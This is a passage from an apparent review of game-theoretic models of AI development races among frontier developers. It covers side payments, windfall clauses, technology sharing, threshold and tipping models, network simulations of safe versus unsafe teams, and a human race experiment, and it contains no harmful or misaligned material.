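| Gain to each developer from one measure | Members | Total payoff under the agreement | Total payoff if all five acted |
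|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| 9 | 2 | 70 | 175 |

All five join only when there is little to gain from cooperating. As the measures become more valuable, fewer members are needed to make acting worthwhile, so the rest can leave the work to them.

The number of parties matters too. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can do little better than no cooperation at all. If 100 developers each gained 4 from every measure, still only three would join, and they would achieve 3 per cent of what full cooperation could. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives more reason for hope about small groups. It cites a successful treaty on North Pacific fur seals among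 just four countries. Frontier AI, with only a few developers, is closer to that case than to a climate treaty.

Unlike states, companies can also use courts, which Barrett notes can enforce a contract between firms where their cooperation is legal. Enforcement would stop a developer from breaking an agreement it had signed, but it would not make the developer sign, and the limit of three in the example comes from developers not signing. Where cooperation is illegal, firms may not be able to negotiate openly at all.

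### What inequality changes

When five developers have gains of 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2, an agreement without side payments achieves nothing extra. The first developer still acts alone, because each of the others would lose 8 by joining, which is the cost of its measure minus its own gain.

Payments change this. If all five act, the first developer gets 50 and each of the others gets 0. If one of the others left, it would get 8, because the remaining four would continue. But if the first developer left, the rest would stop, since a measure is worth only 8 to the four of them together. The first developer would then act alone and get 2. If it pays each of the others between 8 and 12, no member gains by leaving.

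| | Total payoff with gains of 4 each | Total payoff with gains of 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 (nobody acts) | 10 (one acts) |
| Agreement without side payments | 30 (three act) | 10 (one acts) |
| Agreement with side payments | 30 (three act) | 50 (all act) |

Payments do not help the equal group. Its members would have 50 to divide if all five acted, but each could get 16 by leaving, so keeping all five in would take 80. The unequal group needs only 34, which is 2 for the first developer and 8 for each of the others. The first developer can afford to pay the others to stay because it would lose so much if the agreement collapsed.

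A moderate difference in gains has a weaker effect. With gains of 8, 3, 3, 3 and 3, payments can sustain an agreement among four developers, including the one that gains 8. They can't sustain an agreement among all five, because the developer that gains 8 could leave and benefit for free while the other four would continue without it.

Models in which parties choose how much to contribute give similar results. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) studies a model in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If the parties are identical, three of them form an agreement, however many parties there are. Without side payments, the agreement usually has fewer than three members if the parties differ only in benefits or only in costs. The same is true if they differ in both and those with the largest benefits also have the highest costs.

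The exception is a group in which the parties with the most to gain can also act at the lowest cost. Finus and McGinty give an example in which ten parties all stay in an agreement without payments, and their total payoff is about 50 per cent higher than with no cooperation. But the inequality in this example is extreme, since two parties receive 84 per cent of the benefit and their costs rise with effort less than a thousandth as fast as the others' costs.

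An agreement can also have many members and achieve little. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, found that large agreements without side payments are possible only if they include countries that contribute very little. Similarly, an AI safety agreement could have many signatories that mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

With payments, the agreement in Finus and McGinty's model always has at least three members. All parties can remain members if the benefits are concentrated enough, for example if one party receives 65 per cent and another 30 per cent. Differences in cost do less to hold an agreement together. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge likewise found in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* that inequality makes little difference if countries differ only in their costs or do not use payments.

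The gains can be large. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated agreements among 20 countries. In one case, unequal countries achieved 47 per cent of the emissions cuts that full cooperation would add, compared with 5 per cent for identical countries. They also achieved 72 per cent of the possible gain in total payoff, compared with 9 per cent. Finus and McGinty changed the subtitle of *The anti-paradox of cooperation* (2019) from "Diversity pays!" to "Diversity may pay!" when they published it. The new subtitle better reflects how much the gains depend on the kind of inequality and on payments.

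Payments must also be divided so that no member gains by leaving. In Finus and McGinty's scheme, each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains. In the example, the first part takes 34 of the total of 50, leaving 16. If the members divide that equally, the first developer ends up with 5.2 and each of the others with 11.2. Dividing the whole 50 in proportion to benefits would give each small beneficiary 5, and all of them would leave to get 8, even though this division might seem fairer. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* shows that several standard rules for dividing gains can fail in climate agreements because they don't guarantee each member what it would get by leaving.

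The payments may be very large. *Side payments*, a simulation study of climate clubs, found that one or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of global emissions, but only if the global benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the costs. The payments came to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### How AI safety differs from climate policy

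In these climate models, every country's contribution adds to the total, so a partial agreement does some good. Safety may instead be a weakest-link good. Suppose the five measures protect anyone only if all five developers adopt them, and complete protection is still worth 60 to the first developer and 10 to each of the others.

Leaving is now much less attractive. A small beneficiary that left would get 0 instead of 8, because the protection would disappear, so a token payment would be enough to keep it in the agreement. Five equal developers would need no payments, since each would get 10 under the agreement and 0 if it left. But every member also has a veto, so any of them could hold out for a large share of the total of 50, and the agreement could fail because they could not agree on how to divide it.

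Some developers may also be too expensive to persuade. Suppose that holding back would cost one of the small beneficiaries 70 instead of 10, because it has a good chance of winning the race. If all five held back, they would lose 10 in total, so no payment could bring that developer in without making someone else worse off. In the original example, the other four could still form an agreement worth 32 to them. With a weakest-link risk, they would achieve nothing, because one reckless outsider would set the danger for everyone.

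Competition for a prize makes leaving an agreement more attractive. A country that stays out of a climate treaty avoids some costs, but a developer that stays out of a safety agreement may also win the race. If leaving gives each small beneficiary in the original example an additional competitive advantage worth v, and the first developer's payoff from leaving is still 2, the five members need a total of 34 + 4v to stay. They have only 50 to divide, so payments can't keep all five in the agreement if v is above 4.

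In Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, changed the incentives in another way. Industrial countries gained so much from banning the most harmful chemicals that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The difficulty was making a ban attractive to poorer countries and keeping production from moving outside the treaty. Side payments could help with the first, and the treaty restricted trade with non-members to address the second. The 1997 Kyoto climate agreement had no comparable way to discourage countries from staying out.

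AI developers and their governments could similarly restrict outsiders' access to chips, customers or partners. If this lowered a small beneficiary's payoff from staying outside the agreement by 4 in the original example, the payment needed to keep it in would fall from 8 to 4. Such a restriction works only on developers that depend on chips, customers or partners the members control.

### Sharing the winner's profits

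The winner can also make a side payment out of the prize. In the RAND example with c = 1, suppose the winner must pass slightly more than 2 of its payoff of 10 to the loser. This lowers D from 2 to just below 1 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Two equal countries lose nothing on average by agreeing to this transfer, because each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning would expect to pay about seven times as often as it received, so it would need a large enough gain in safety to make up for the difference.

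Under the windfall clause mentioned earlier, the winner donates to good causes instead of paying the loser. Its original purpose was mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues show that it could also make the race safer, because a losing developer still values some of what the donations achieve.

They add two quantities to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. One is τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other is how bad the developers think it is for the money to go to these causes, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning and keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause takes effect only if every developer signs, so nobody has to give up profits while a rival keeps its own.

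In the earlier case with public capabilities, enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4. Suppose that both developers in this case rate the donations at 0.2.

| Share of the prize promised | Probability of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

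If the leader promises the follower a share of the prize, the follower loses less when it is beaten. It then has less reason to undercut the leader, so the leader can take more precautions. Promising about 65 per cent gives away most of the prize but more than doubles the leader's payoff, because the leader no longer faces a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Promising more than this only reduces the leader's payoff.

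In this case, the leader would accept some clause if it rated the donations below about 0.71. That limit is higher in closer and more dangerous races. But in this model, a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead already takes no risk, so signing would cost it money without benefiting it. Because every developer must sign, it would block the clause. Blocking it is harmless if only the winner can cause a disaster. If a careless follower can cause one too, the leader might gain from paying, but the calculations of Bova and colleagues do not cover that case.

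The greatest weakness is that the payment comes only after the race ends. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. If the follower expects this, the promise does nothing to slow the race. Payments made during the race avoid this problem, but they are likely to be much smaller than the final prize.

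### Paying with technology

A leading developer can offer a follower access to its models as a side payment. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology avoids the growing gap between the two that undermines regular cash payments. A single large cash payment fails because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

Stafford and Trager take their example from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons offer help with civilian nuclear technology to states that agree not to seek such weapons. They report that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons. But other factors also contributed to such decisions, including protection by nuclear-armed allies, and critics of the policy argue that the help itself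 spread weapons technology.

An AI agreement could run into the same problem, since a model that helps a follower's customers may also help its researchers. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share everything it discovered before a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. The follower would then receive technology the leader had already tested, and would avoid some of the accidents of deploying first. Their results do not require perfect monitoring. A follower that can cheat a little may be more willing to join, and large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and purchases that others would notice.

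Computing power is a riskier form of payment because developers also need it to race. Renting it out is safer than handing over chips, since the owner can cut off access if the follower breaks the agreement. For the same reason, letting the follower use a model through the leader's servers is safer than giving it a copy.

Shared safety research has the opposite limitation, since it is a poor reward for a developer that cares little about safety. It works best when a follower is willing to take precautions but can't afford them. In the original example, research that cut the cost of a measure from 10 to below 2 would lead every small beneficiary to act without any agreement. A leader could share the research only with members to encourage others to join, but outsiders would then remain more dangerous than necessary. If outsiders can cause a disaster that harms everyone, publishing the research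 may be better than using it to bargain.

### Does paying the reckless reward recklessness?

A scheme that gives members what they could get by leaving pays the most to those that would do best outside. Suppose one of the four small beneficiaries convinces the others that it would get 12 by leaving, rather than 8, because it is willing to race. Only 12 remains to divide after each member receives what it could get by leaving.

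| | All small beneficiaries would get 8 outside | One would get 12 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Large beneficiary | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Developer willing to race | – | 14.4 |
| Each other small beneficiary | 11.2 | 10.4 |

Becoming more threatening raises the developer's payoff by 3.2 and lowers each of the four others' payoffs by 0.8. The developer would therefore gain by spending anything less than 3.2 on preparing to race, even if it never intended to race. If all four small beneficiaries did the same, the members would need the full 50, and any further threat would break the agreement. Payments could also attract new companies that had no serious plan to build frontier AI but could credibly claim that they might.

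However, refusing to make side payments reduces the total payoff in this example from 50 to 10, so the group does much better by paying, even after giving the most threatening developer a larger share. Whether paying is worthwhile depends on how much more recklessness it encourages.

The terms of the payment can reduce that incentive. Members could pay a fixed amount for each verified safety measure, whoever carries it out, so that a careful developer earns as much as a reckless one. A payment of 12 each would keep even the more threatening developer in the agreement and leave the large beneficiary with 2, the same as it would get by acting alone. Members would have to set the amount in advance, because otherwise any developer could raise it for everyone by threatening to race. They could also base payments on each developer's capability at a past date, so that preparing for a race after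 that date would earn a developer nothing.

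## Influential developers, networks and tipping points

Paying every developer to hold back can be expensive, and it may be unnecessary, because some developers might adopt a safety practice without payment once enough others have. A policy could then concentrate on the few developers whose choices influence the rest. Which developers these are depends on how many others each developer waits for before adopting the practice, and on whose conduct it watches.

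### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many other people make them, such as joining a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

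The same thing can happen with five developers that are deciding whether to adopt a safety practice.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Developers that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three of these groups have the same average threshold, but every developer adopts the practice in one and none do in another. A model that gave every developer the average threshold would predict no adoption in any of the four groups.

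In the third group, a regulator would need to persuade only one of the four holdouts, no matter which, to adopt the practice. The other three would follow, and the first would then have no reason to abandon it.

In larger groups, a small increase in variety can suddenly change the outcome. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12, the number of rioters rises slowly to six. Just beyond that point the number jumps to nearly 100, then falls gradually towards 50 as the standard deviation increases further.

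Varied thresholds also make a practice easier to undo. Suppose all five developers in the first row have adopted it and the one with threshold 0 drops it. The developer with threshold 4 now sees only three others using it, so it drops the practice too, and the rest follow one by one. Five developers with threshold 2 would never adopt the practice on their own, but if something led them all to adopt it, two could drop it and the other three would keep it.

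The RAND payoffs show where such thresholds might come from. Suppose five developers compete in pairs, with D = 2 and c = 5 in each pair, and each must make the same choice against all four rivals. Compared with racing, holding back gains a developer 3 against each rival that also holds back and loses it 2 against each rival that races. A developer therefore holds back once two others do. With c = 10, it needs only one other to hold back. With D = 7 and c = 5, it races however many others hold back, because it is in a prisoner's dilemma with each rival.

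In the RAND model, a country always does better to race if its rival is racing, so no values of D and c produce a threshold of 0. The first developer to hold back would need a reason from outside the model, such as a law, customers who pay for safety, or a belief that its own entry would add to the danger.

### What an outcome reveals about preferences

A chain of adoption can break by chance. Granovetter supposes that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. About 37 per cent of crowds have nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent have one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although they come from the same population as crowds in which everyone riots.

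Suppose each of five developers adopts a practice once a certain number of the others have, and that number is chosen at random from 0 to 4. All five would adopt the practice 41 per cent of the time, and none would adopt it 33 per cent of the time. If the industry ignores a safety practice, its members may oppose it, or it may only be that nobody was willing to be the second to adopt it.

These calculations treat every developer as equally influential. Granovetter also considers a crowd in which friends count double. A man with a threshold of 50 per cent would not join a riot if 48 people out of 100 were rioting. But if 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are among the rioters, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

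Similarly, suppose that in the group with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the others count the first developer as two. Both developers with threshold 2 adopt after it does, and the rest follow. If the others counted the developer with threshold 4 as two instead, adoption would still stop at one developer.

In Granovetter's simulations, friendships broke the chain of people joining a riot more readily than they repaired it. The crowd that would have produced one rioter without friendships rarely produced more than five or ten with them, while the crowd that would have rioted in full most often produced only one, under most of the friendship patterns tested. A long chain can break in many places, so unequal influence is more likely to help when the group is small or when its influential members are willing to act early.

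### Small groups that tip the rest

The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2010) study games that have one equilibrium in which nobody acts and another in which everybody does, and in which each player who acts makes acting more attractive to the others. They ask which players could move the whole group from one equilibrium to the other. A tipping set is a group of players such that, once they decide to act, the only equilibrium is for everyone else to act too.

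In one example, each of ten players gets 4 by doing nothing. A player who acts gets 1 for every other player who acts, so each would get 9 if everyone acted. If any five players act, they tip the rest, because each of the other five would then get at least 5 by acting.

Heal and Kunreuther prove that when players differ in influence, but each affects all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the most influential players. For example, among five developers with threshold 2, any two can tip the others, but a developer that counts as two can tip them alone.

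When players have equal influence, the important one may be the most reluctant. In another of their examples, player 1 gets 0.91 by doing nothing, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to player 10, who gets 9.1. As before, a player who acts gets 1 for every other player who acts. If player 10 acts, player 1 gets 1 by joining, which is more than 0.91. Player 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the chain continues through player 9. If player 5 acts instead, players 1 to 4 join, and the chain stops.

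Universal action is not quite an equilibrium under the numbers in this example, although Heal and Kunreuther treat it as one. Once everyone acts, player 10 gets 9 but could get 9.1 by stopping, and all the others would then stop in turn. A side payment of slightly more than 0.1 would prevent this. The other nine could easily afford it, since together they gain about 40 from universal action. But player 10 would have a strong bargaining position and could ask for much more.

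A developer can lose by holding back first, even if it would benefit in the end. In the five-developer race with D = 2 and c = 5, each developer gets 4 in total if all of them race. A developer that holds back alone gets −4, and no others follow. If two hold back together, each gets 3 until the others respond, and 24 once everyone holds back. Two developers would therefore each give up little by making a pact, provided the others respond before a breakthrough decides the race.

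*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) finds that, in a related model of airline security and vaccination, the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to persuade. This may not hold for AI developers if the most influential one also has the most to gain from racing.

### When one adoption encourages another

Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in an earlier version of their paper on tipping, describe several historical chains of adoption. The United States introduced unleaded petrol first and bore the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries, which made the change easier for other countries. Germany adopted it before Italy, and because many German tourists drove to Italy, parts of Italy sold it before the law required it. Air bags became cheaper as more carmakers installed them. Heal and Kunreuther also cite a study in which countries were more likely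 to ratify the Montreal Protocol after others had.

In the first two cases, early adopters made adoption easier for those that followed. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a safety test that others can easily use. Holding back from training new models would not make it easier for others to do so, and might make racing more attractive to a rival that saw a chance to overtake the developer.

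Tipping requires that one party's action strengthens the others' reasons to act. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that climate talks may work this way, so a small group of countries could bring in the rest. In Barrett's model of environmental agreements, by contrast, countries benefit from an agreement without joining it, so an early group cannot bring in the rest. The two views differ on whether action by some countries makes action by others cheaper or just less necessary.

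In an AI race, a weakest-link risk favours tipping because a developer's precautions are worth more when all the others are careful too. In the example from Roussel and colleagues with C = 2.5 and a capability gap of 0.2, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader can't tip it towards caution. If adopting safe practices is a coordination game and a capability race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in *GT-HarmBench*, a few influential developers might spread a testing standard through the industry without being able to slow the race.

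### A race on a network

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places developers on a network, where each competes with its neighbours and copies only them, whereas threshold models usually assume that everyone can see everyone else. The paper uses the evolutionary race described at the start, reduced to two strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

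Each simulation begins with a random mixture of the two strategies. Every team races separately against each of its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. A randomly chosen team, A, then compares its total with that of a random neighbour, B, and copies B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are their totals. A copies B half the time if their totals are equal, 73 per cent of the time if B is ahead by 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if B is ahead by 5. In a short race, two safe teams each receive about 50 per round from the prize alone, so teams almost always copy a more successful neighbour.

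Cimpeanu and colleagues compare four kinds of network.

| Network | Teams | Links per team | Unsafe play in short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph (everyone linked to everyone) | 100 | 99 | As in the original model |
| Square lattice (a grid) | 1,024 | 4 | Almost unchanged |
| Scale-free, few triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal | Lower in most of the range |
| Scale-free, many triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal | Lower still |

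In a scale-free network, most teams have only a few links, while a few teams, called hubs, have many. Each time the number of links doubles, the number of teams with that many links falls roughly eightfold. In the version with few triangles (sets of three teams all linked to each other), new teams are more likely to link to teams that already have many links. In the other version, a new team links to two teams that are already linked, so a team's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

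The prize is again 10,000, and the revenue and safety cost are the same as in the simulations of sanctions and rewards. A short race takes 100 steps and a long one takes a million. Cimpeanu and colleagues vary the probability of disaster from 0 to 1. They also vary the speed of unsafe teams from 1 to 5 in short races and the chance of detection from 0 to 1 in long ones. Each result for a scale-free network is the average of 250 runs, 25 on each of ten networks.

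In the dilemma zone, teams would do better if all were safe, but imitation favours unsafe play. The lattice moves the upper edge of this zone very slightly towards safety, and giving every team eight neighbours instead of four makes hardly any difference, so having only a few neighbours has little effect by itself. Scale-free networks considerably reduce unsafe play in the zone, though the zone remains. The improvement is largest when the disaster probability is fairly high, around 0.65 to 0.78, and disappears near the bottom of the zone.

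### Why hubs favour safety in short races

The simplified payoffs for a short race may explain this. At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.5, a safe team gets 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team gets 1.5 and 0.75 respectively. A hub might have 50 links while its other neighbours have only a few each.

| Hub's strategy | Half of its neighbours are safe | All of its neighbours have copied it |
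|---|---|---|
| Safe | 25 | 50 |
| Unsafe | 56 | 37.5 |

A hub, safe or unsafe, earns far more than an ordinary neighbour, which has four links and earns at most 6, so the neighbours tend to copy the hub. An unsafe hub then loses the safe rivals it was exploiting, while a safe hub gains safe partners. If an unsafe hub later compares its total with a safe hub's, it copies the safe hub.

Once each hub's neighbours have copied it, a safe hub earns more than an equally connected unsafe one if s(1 − p_r) is less than 1. Under the same condition, all teams do better if everyone is safe. Hubs therefore tend to push the population towards what is best for the teams, but not reliably. The unsafe hub earns more at first, so if the two hubs compare total earnings before their neighbours have responded, the safe one becomes unsafe.

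Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, find a similar effect in public goods games. Although each game between neighbours is a prisoner's dilemma, a population on an unequal network behaves as if it were playing a coordination game. Cooperation does especially well when each cooperator contributes the same total amount, divided among all its games.

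Suppose two players can each contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. A hub with 50 partners that contributes 1 in every game puts in 50 and gets back 37.5 from its own contributions, so it loses 12.5 by cooperating. If it instead divides a total contribution of 1 among the 50 games, it gets back 0.75 and loses 0.25, so it can set an example at little loss to itself.

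Some safety work has this cost structure, since a developer can test a model once and use the results in every market where it sells the model. Slower development, however, delays the developer in all of those markets at once. In the race studied by Cimpeanu and colleagues, a safe hub moves more slowly and incurs the safety cost in every contest, so the finding about shared costs does not apply to it.

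### Fixing hubs to safe play

Cimpeanu and colleagues also test what happens if some teams always play safe and never copy anyone. They start with the best-connected team and add the next best-connected teams until they have included the top 10 per cent. The table gives their results at a speed of 1.5, with payoffs calculated from their formulas and scaled so that a team in an all-safe population gets 1.

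| Race | Disaster probability | Payoff if all are unsafe | Effect of fixing the best-connected teams to safe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.75 | Unsafe play falls sharply as hubs become safe, then levels off |
| Short | 0.1 | 1.35 | Unsafe play falls more gradually |
| Long | 0.3 | 0.90 | One safe team at the largest hub usually converts everyone |
| Long | 0.1 | 1.15 | One safe team at the largest hub usually converts everyone |

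In the long races, a single team, 0.1 per cent of the population, is usually enough, but short races require more. Safety rises less steeply when Cimpeanu and colleagues start with the less connected teams among the top 10 per cent. Fixing only a tenth of the hubs does not remove the problem, even if those teams also receive extra speed or so much money that every neighbour wants to copy them. In a complete graph, where no team has more links than another, fixing 10 per cent of the teams has very little effect on the rest.

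The second and fourth rows show the harm to innovation. When the disaster probability is 0.1, the teams would do better if all of them were unsafe, because they gain more from faster progress than they lose from the risk. In a long race at this probability, one permanently safe hub lowers the average payoff by about 13 per cent, from 1.15 to 1. At a disaster probability of 0.3, the same hub raises it by about 12 per cent. A regulator that made a hub permanently safe without knowing the risk could therefore lower the average payoff about as much as raise it, although the payoff leaves out harm to the public.

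In a short race at low risk, universal safety would reduce the teams' payoffs more, but fewer teams switch to safety in response to the well-connected developers that always act safely. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that getting a few well-connected developers to act safely is a reasonable policy under uncertainty. The argument is stronger for short races than for long ones.

Safe play is already every team's best choice in long races, so the success of a single hub there is less impressive than it sounds. The detection rate in these simulations is 60 per cent, and a team caught playing unsafe loses its revenue for the round to its rival. At a disaster probability of 0.3, a team facing a safe rival gets 1.00 by playing safe and 0.68 by playing unsafe, while a team facing an unsafe rival gets 2.04 and 0.90 respectively. Safe play is also the better choice against either rival at a disaster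 probability of 0.1.

At 0.3, an unsafe team can therefore earn more than a safe one only by having more links. Its neighbours copy it because it earns more, although its strategy would make them poorer. Putting a safe team at the largest hub corrects this mistake, but this result does not show that one influential developer could persuade others to give up something they want.

The same mistake explains a drawback that Cimpeanu and colleagues report. In long races, hubs tend to favour unsafe play whether or not it benefits the group, and scale-free networks sometimes have more unsafe play than equal networks even where safety would be better. Influential developers can spread unsafe practices as well as safe ones, which is a reason for caution about the researchers' suggestion that greater inequality in the network could ease the race.

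### From a thousand teams to a handful

The benefit of unequal networks depends on adding up each team's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide that total by the team's number of links, as if every link took resources to maintain, the results are close to those for equal networks. A safe hub whose neighbours are all safe then scores 1, the same as any other safe team among safe neighbours, while an unsafe team that exploits safe neighbours scores 1.5.

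Adding up payoffs across links may suit firms that compete in many separate markets. It is a poor fit for a race to a single decisive breakthrough, such as the first AGI in the RAND model, because each link in the network model carries its own prize and a hub with 50 links can win 50 of them.

The frontier's small size is another obstacle. If five developers all compete with and watch one another, they form a complete graph, with four links per team and no hubs. The simulations give no reason to expect such a group to be safer than the original model predicts. Smaller developers may watch the leader more closely than it watches them, which could make influence unequal, but Cimpeanu and colleagues study only links along which influence can run both ways. Hundreds of smaller firms that follow a few large suppliers would resemble the simulated networks more closely than the frontier does.

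With so few players, each one also matters more. The simulations average conduct across many teams and runs, but the outcome at the frontier may depend on a single developer's refusal to cooperate. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) suggests that small numbers may also help cooperation. In its model of climate cooperation, agreements within small groups make success considerably more likely than one effort involving most of the population. A pact among a few developers could have the same advantage, but only if developers outside it could not cause the disaster themselves.

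Developers also decide differently from the simulated teams. A company can work out why a rival is successful, so it need not copy the rival's safety policy just because the rival has more customers. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that calculates its best reply races, however many links it or its rivals have. The network helps in short races only because the simulated teams imitate success instead of calculating their best reply.

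The teams in the model differ in their position in the network but not in ability, honesty or attitude to risk. A real hub would probably also be a leader in capability. As earlier models suggest, a large lead could make it easier for the hub to be cautious, but its followers might then take the chance to catch up. A hub could also announce a safety practice and secretly ignore it. In the simulations, a team that copies a safe neighbour becomes safe, but real followers might copy only the announcement.

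Finally, a disaster in the model harms only the unsafe teams, so a fall in unsafe play does not imply an equal fall in the danger to everyone. Suppose each unsafe team in a population of 1,000 had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Reducing the number of unsafe teams from 800 to 200 would still leave an 87 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even with ten unsafe teams, the chance would be almost 10 per cent.

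Threshold models need fewer of these assumptions. They work with any number of developers and do not require developers to imitate rich ones. They do require each developer to see what the others have adopted. Making a prediction would also require knowing every developer's threshold, since a difference of one in a single threshold can determine whether all five developers adopt a practice or only one does.

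## Experiments with people and language models

How far one developer's caution spreads depends on how the others respond, which is an assumption in the models so far. Experiments can show what people do when a rival takes risks or pulls ahead, but the simulated race has to be simple enough to play online in about 20 minutes.

### A race between two people

Domingos and Han ran a race of this kind for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person ran a company competing with the other person's company, under these rules:

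1. In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps.
2. Each round also pays a small income. Two safe players get 1 each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with a probability of 20 per cent, so nobody knows which round will be the last.
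4. The player with more steps wins a prize of 100. Players who tie get 50 each.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

With a cap of 60 per cent, a winner who was unsafe in half of the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of a setback. A player who loses the race can't suffer one. Both players could see each other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress. The prize of 100 was worth £2.

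Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting from the second round.

### The planned tests

Domingos and Han preregistered the study, recording what they would test before they collected the data. They planned to compare the caps of 60 and 90 per cent and to check whether people's attitudes to risk predicted their choices. They found no effect in either test.

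From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8 per cent of the time with a cap of 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent with a cap of 90 per cent. To measure attitudes to risk, Domingos and Han had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They found almost no correlation (−0.015) between the gamble people chose and how often they played unsafely. Whichever gamble people had chosen, they played unsafely between 49 and 62 per cent of the time on average.

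Participants with a cap of 10 per cent chose unsafe development more often, 64.0 per cent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but this comparison was not part of the original plan, because Domingos and Han added the group after seeing that behaviour did not fit their first model. Also, 69 per cent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the groups with caps of 60 and 90 per cent. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

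### Following a rival

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to act unsafely after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002 in the fullest version of the regression).

The coefficient means that a player's odds of being unsafe are about 1.8 times as high if the rival has just been unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. This applies to a player who has just been safe and is about level with the rival.

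The statistical model that Domingos and Han preregistered gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.282 and p = 0.057. It allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, so part of the stronger result may come from lasting differences between pairs. But players who respond to each other would also create such differences, so the preregistered model may remove some of the effect it is meant to measure.

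People who acted unsafely in the first round also tended to do so later, although this result is only marginal once the regression includes the other features of the race. Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

### Falling behind

The evidence on falling behind is less robust than the paper's title suggests. In the regression that includes first-round choices, each step ahead is associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of being unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without first-round choices, the coefficient is −0.238 and is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.113).

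Both figures apply only if both players made safe moves in the previous round. The direction of the effect changes if the player's own last move was unsafe. The table shows the sum of the coefficients for each case.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of unsafe play for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
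| Both players unsafe | +23% |

Among people who had just acted unsafely, those further ahead were therefore more likely to do so again. When Domingos and Han estimate a single effect for all four cases, it is slightly positive and not statistically significant.

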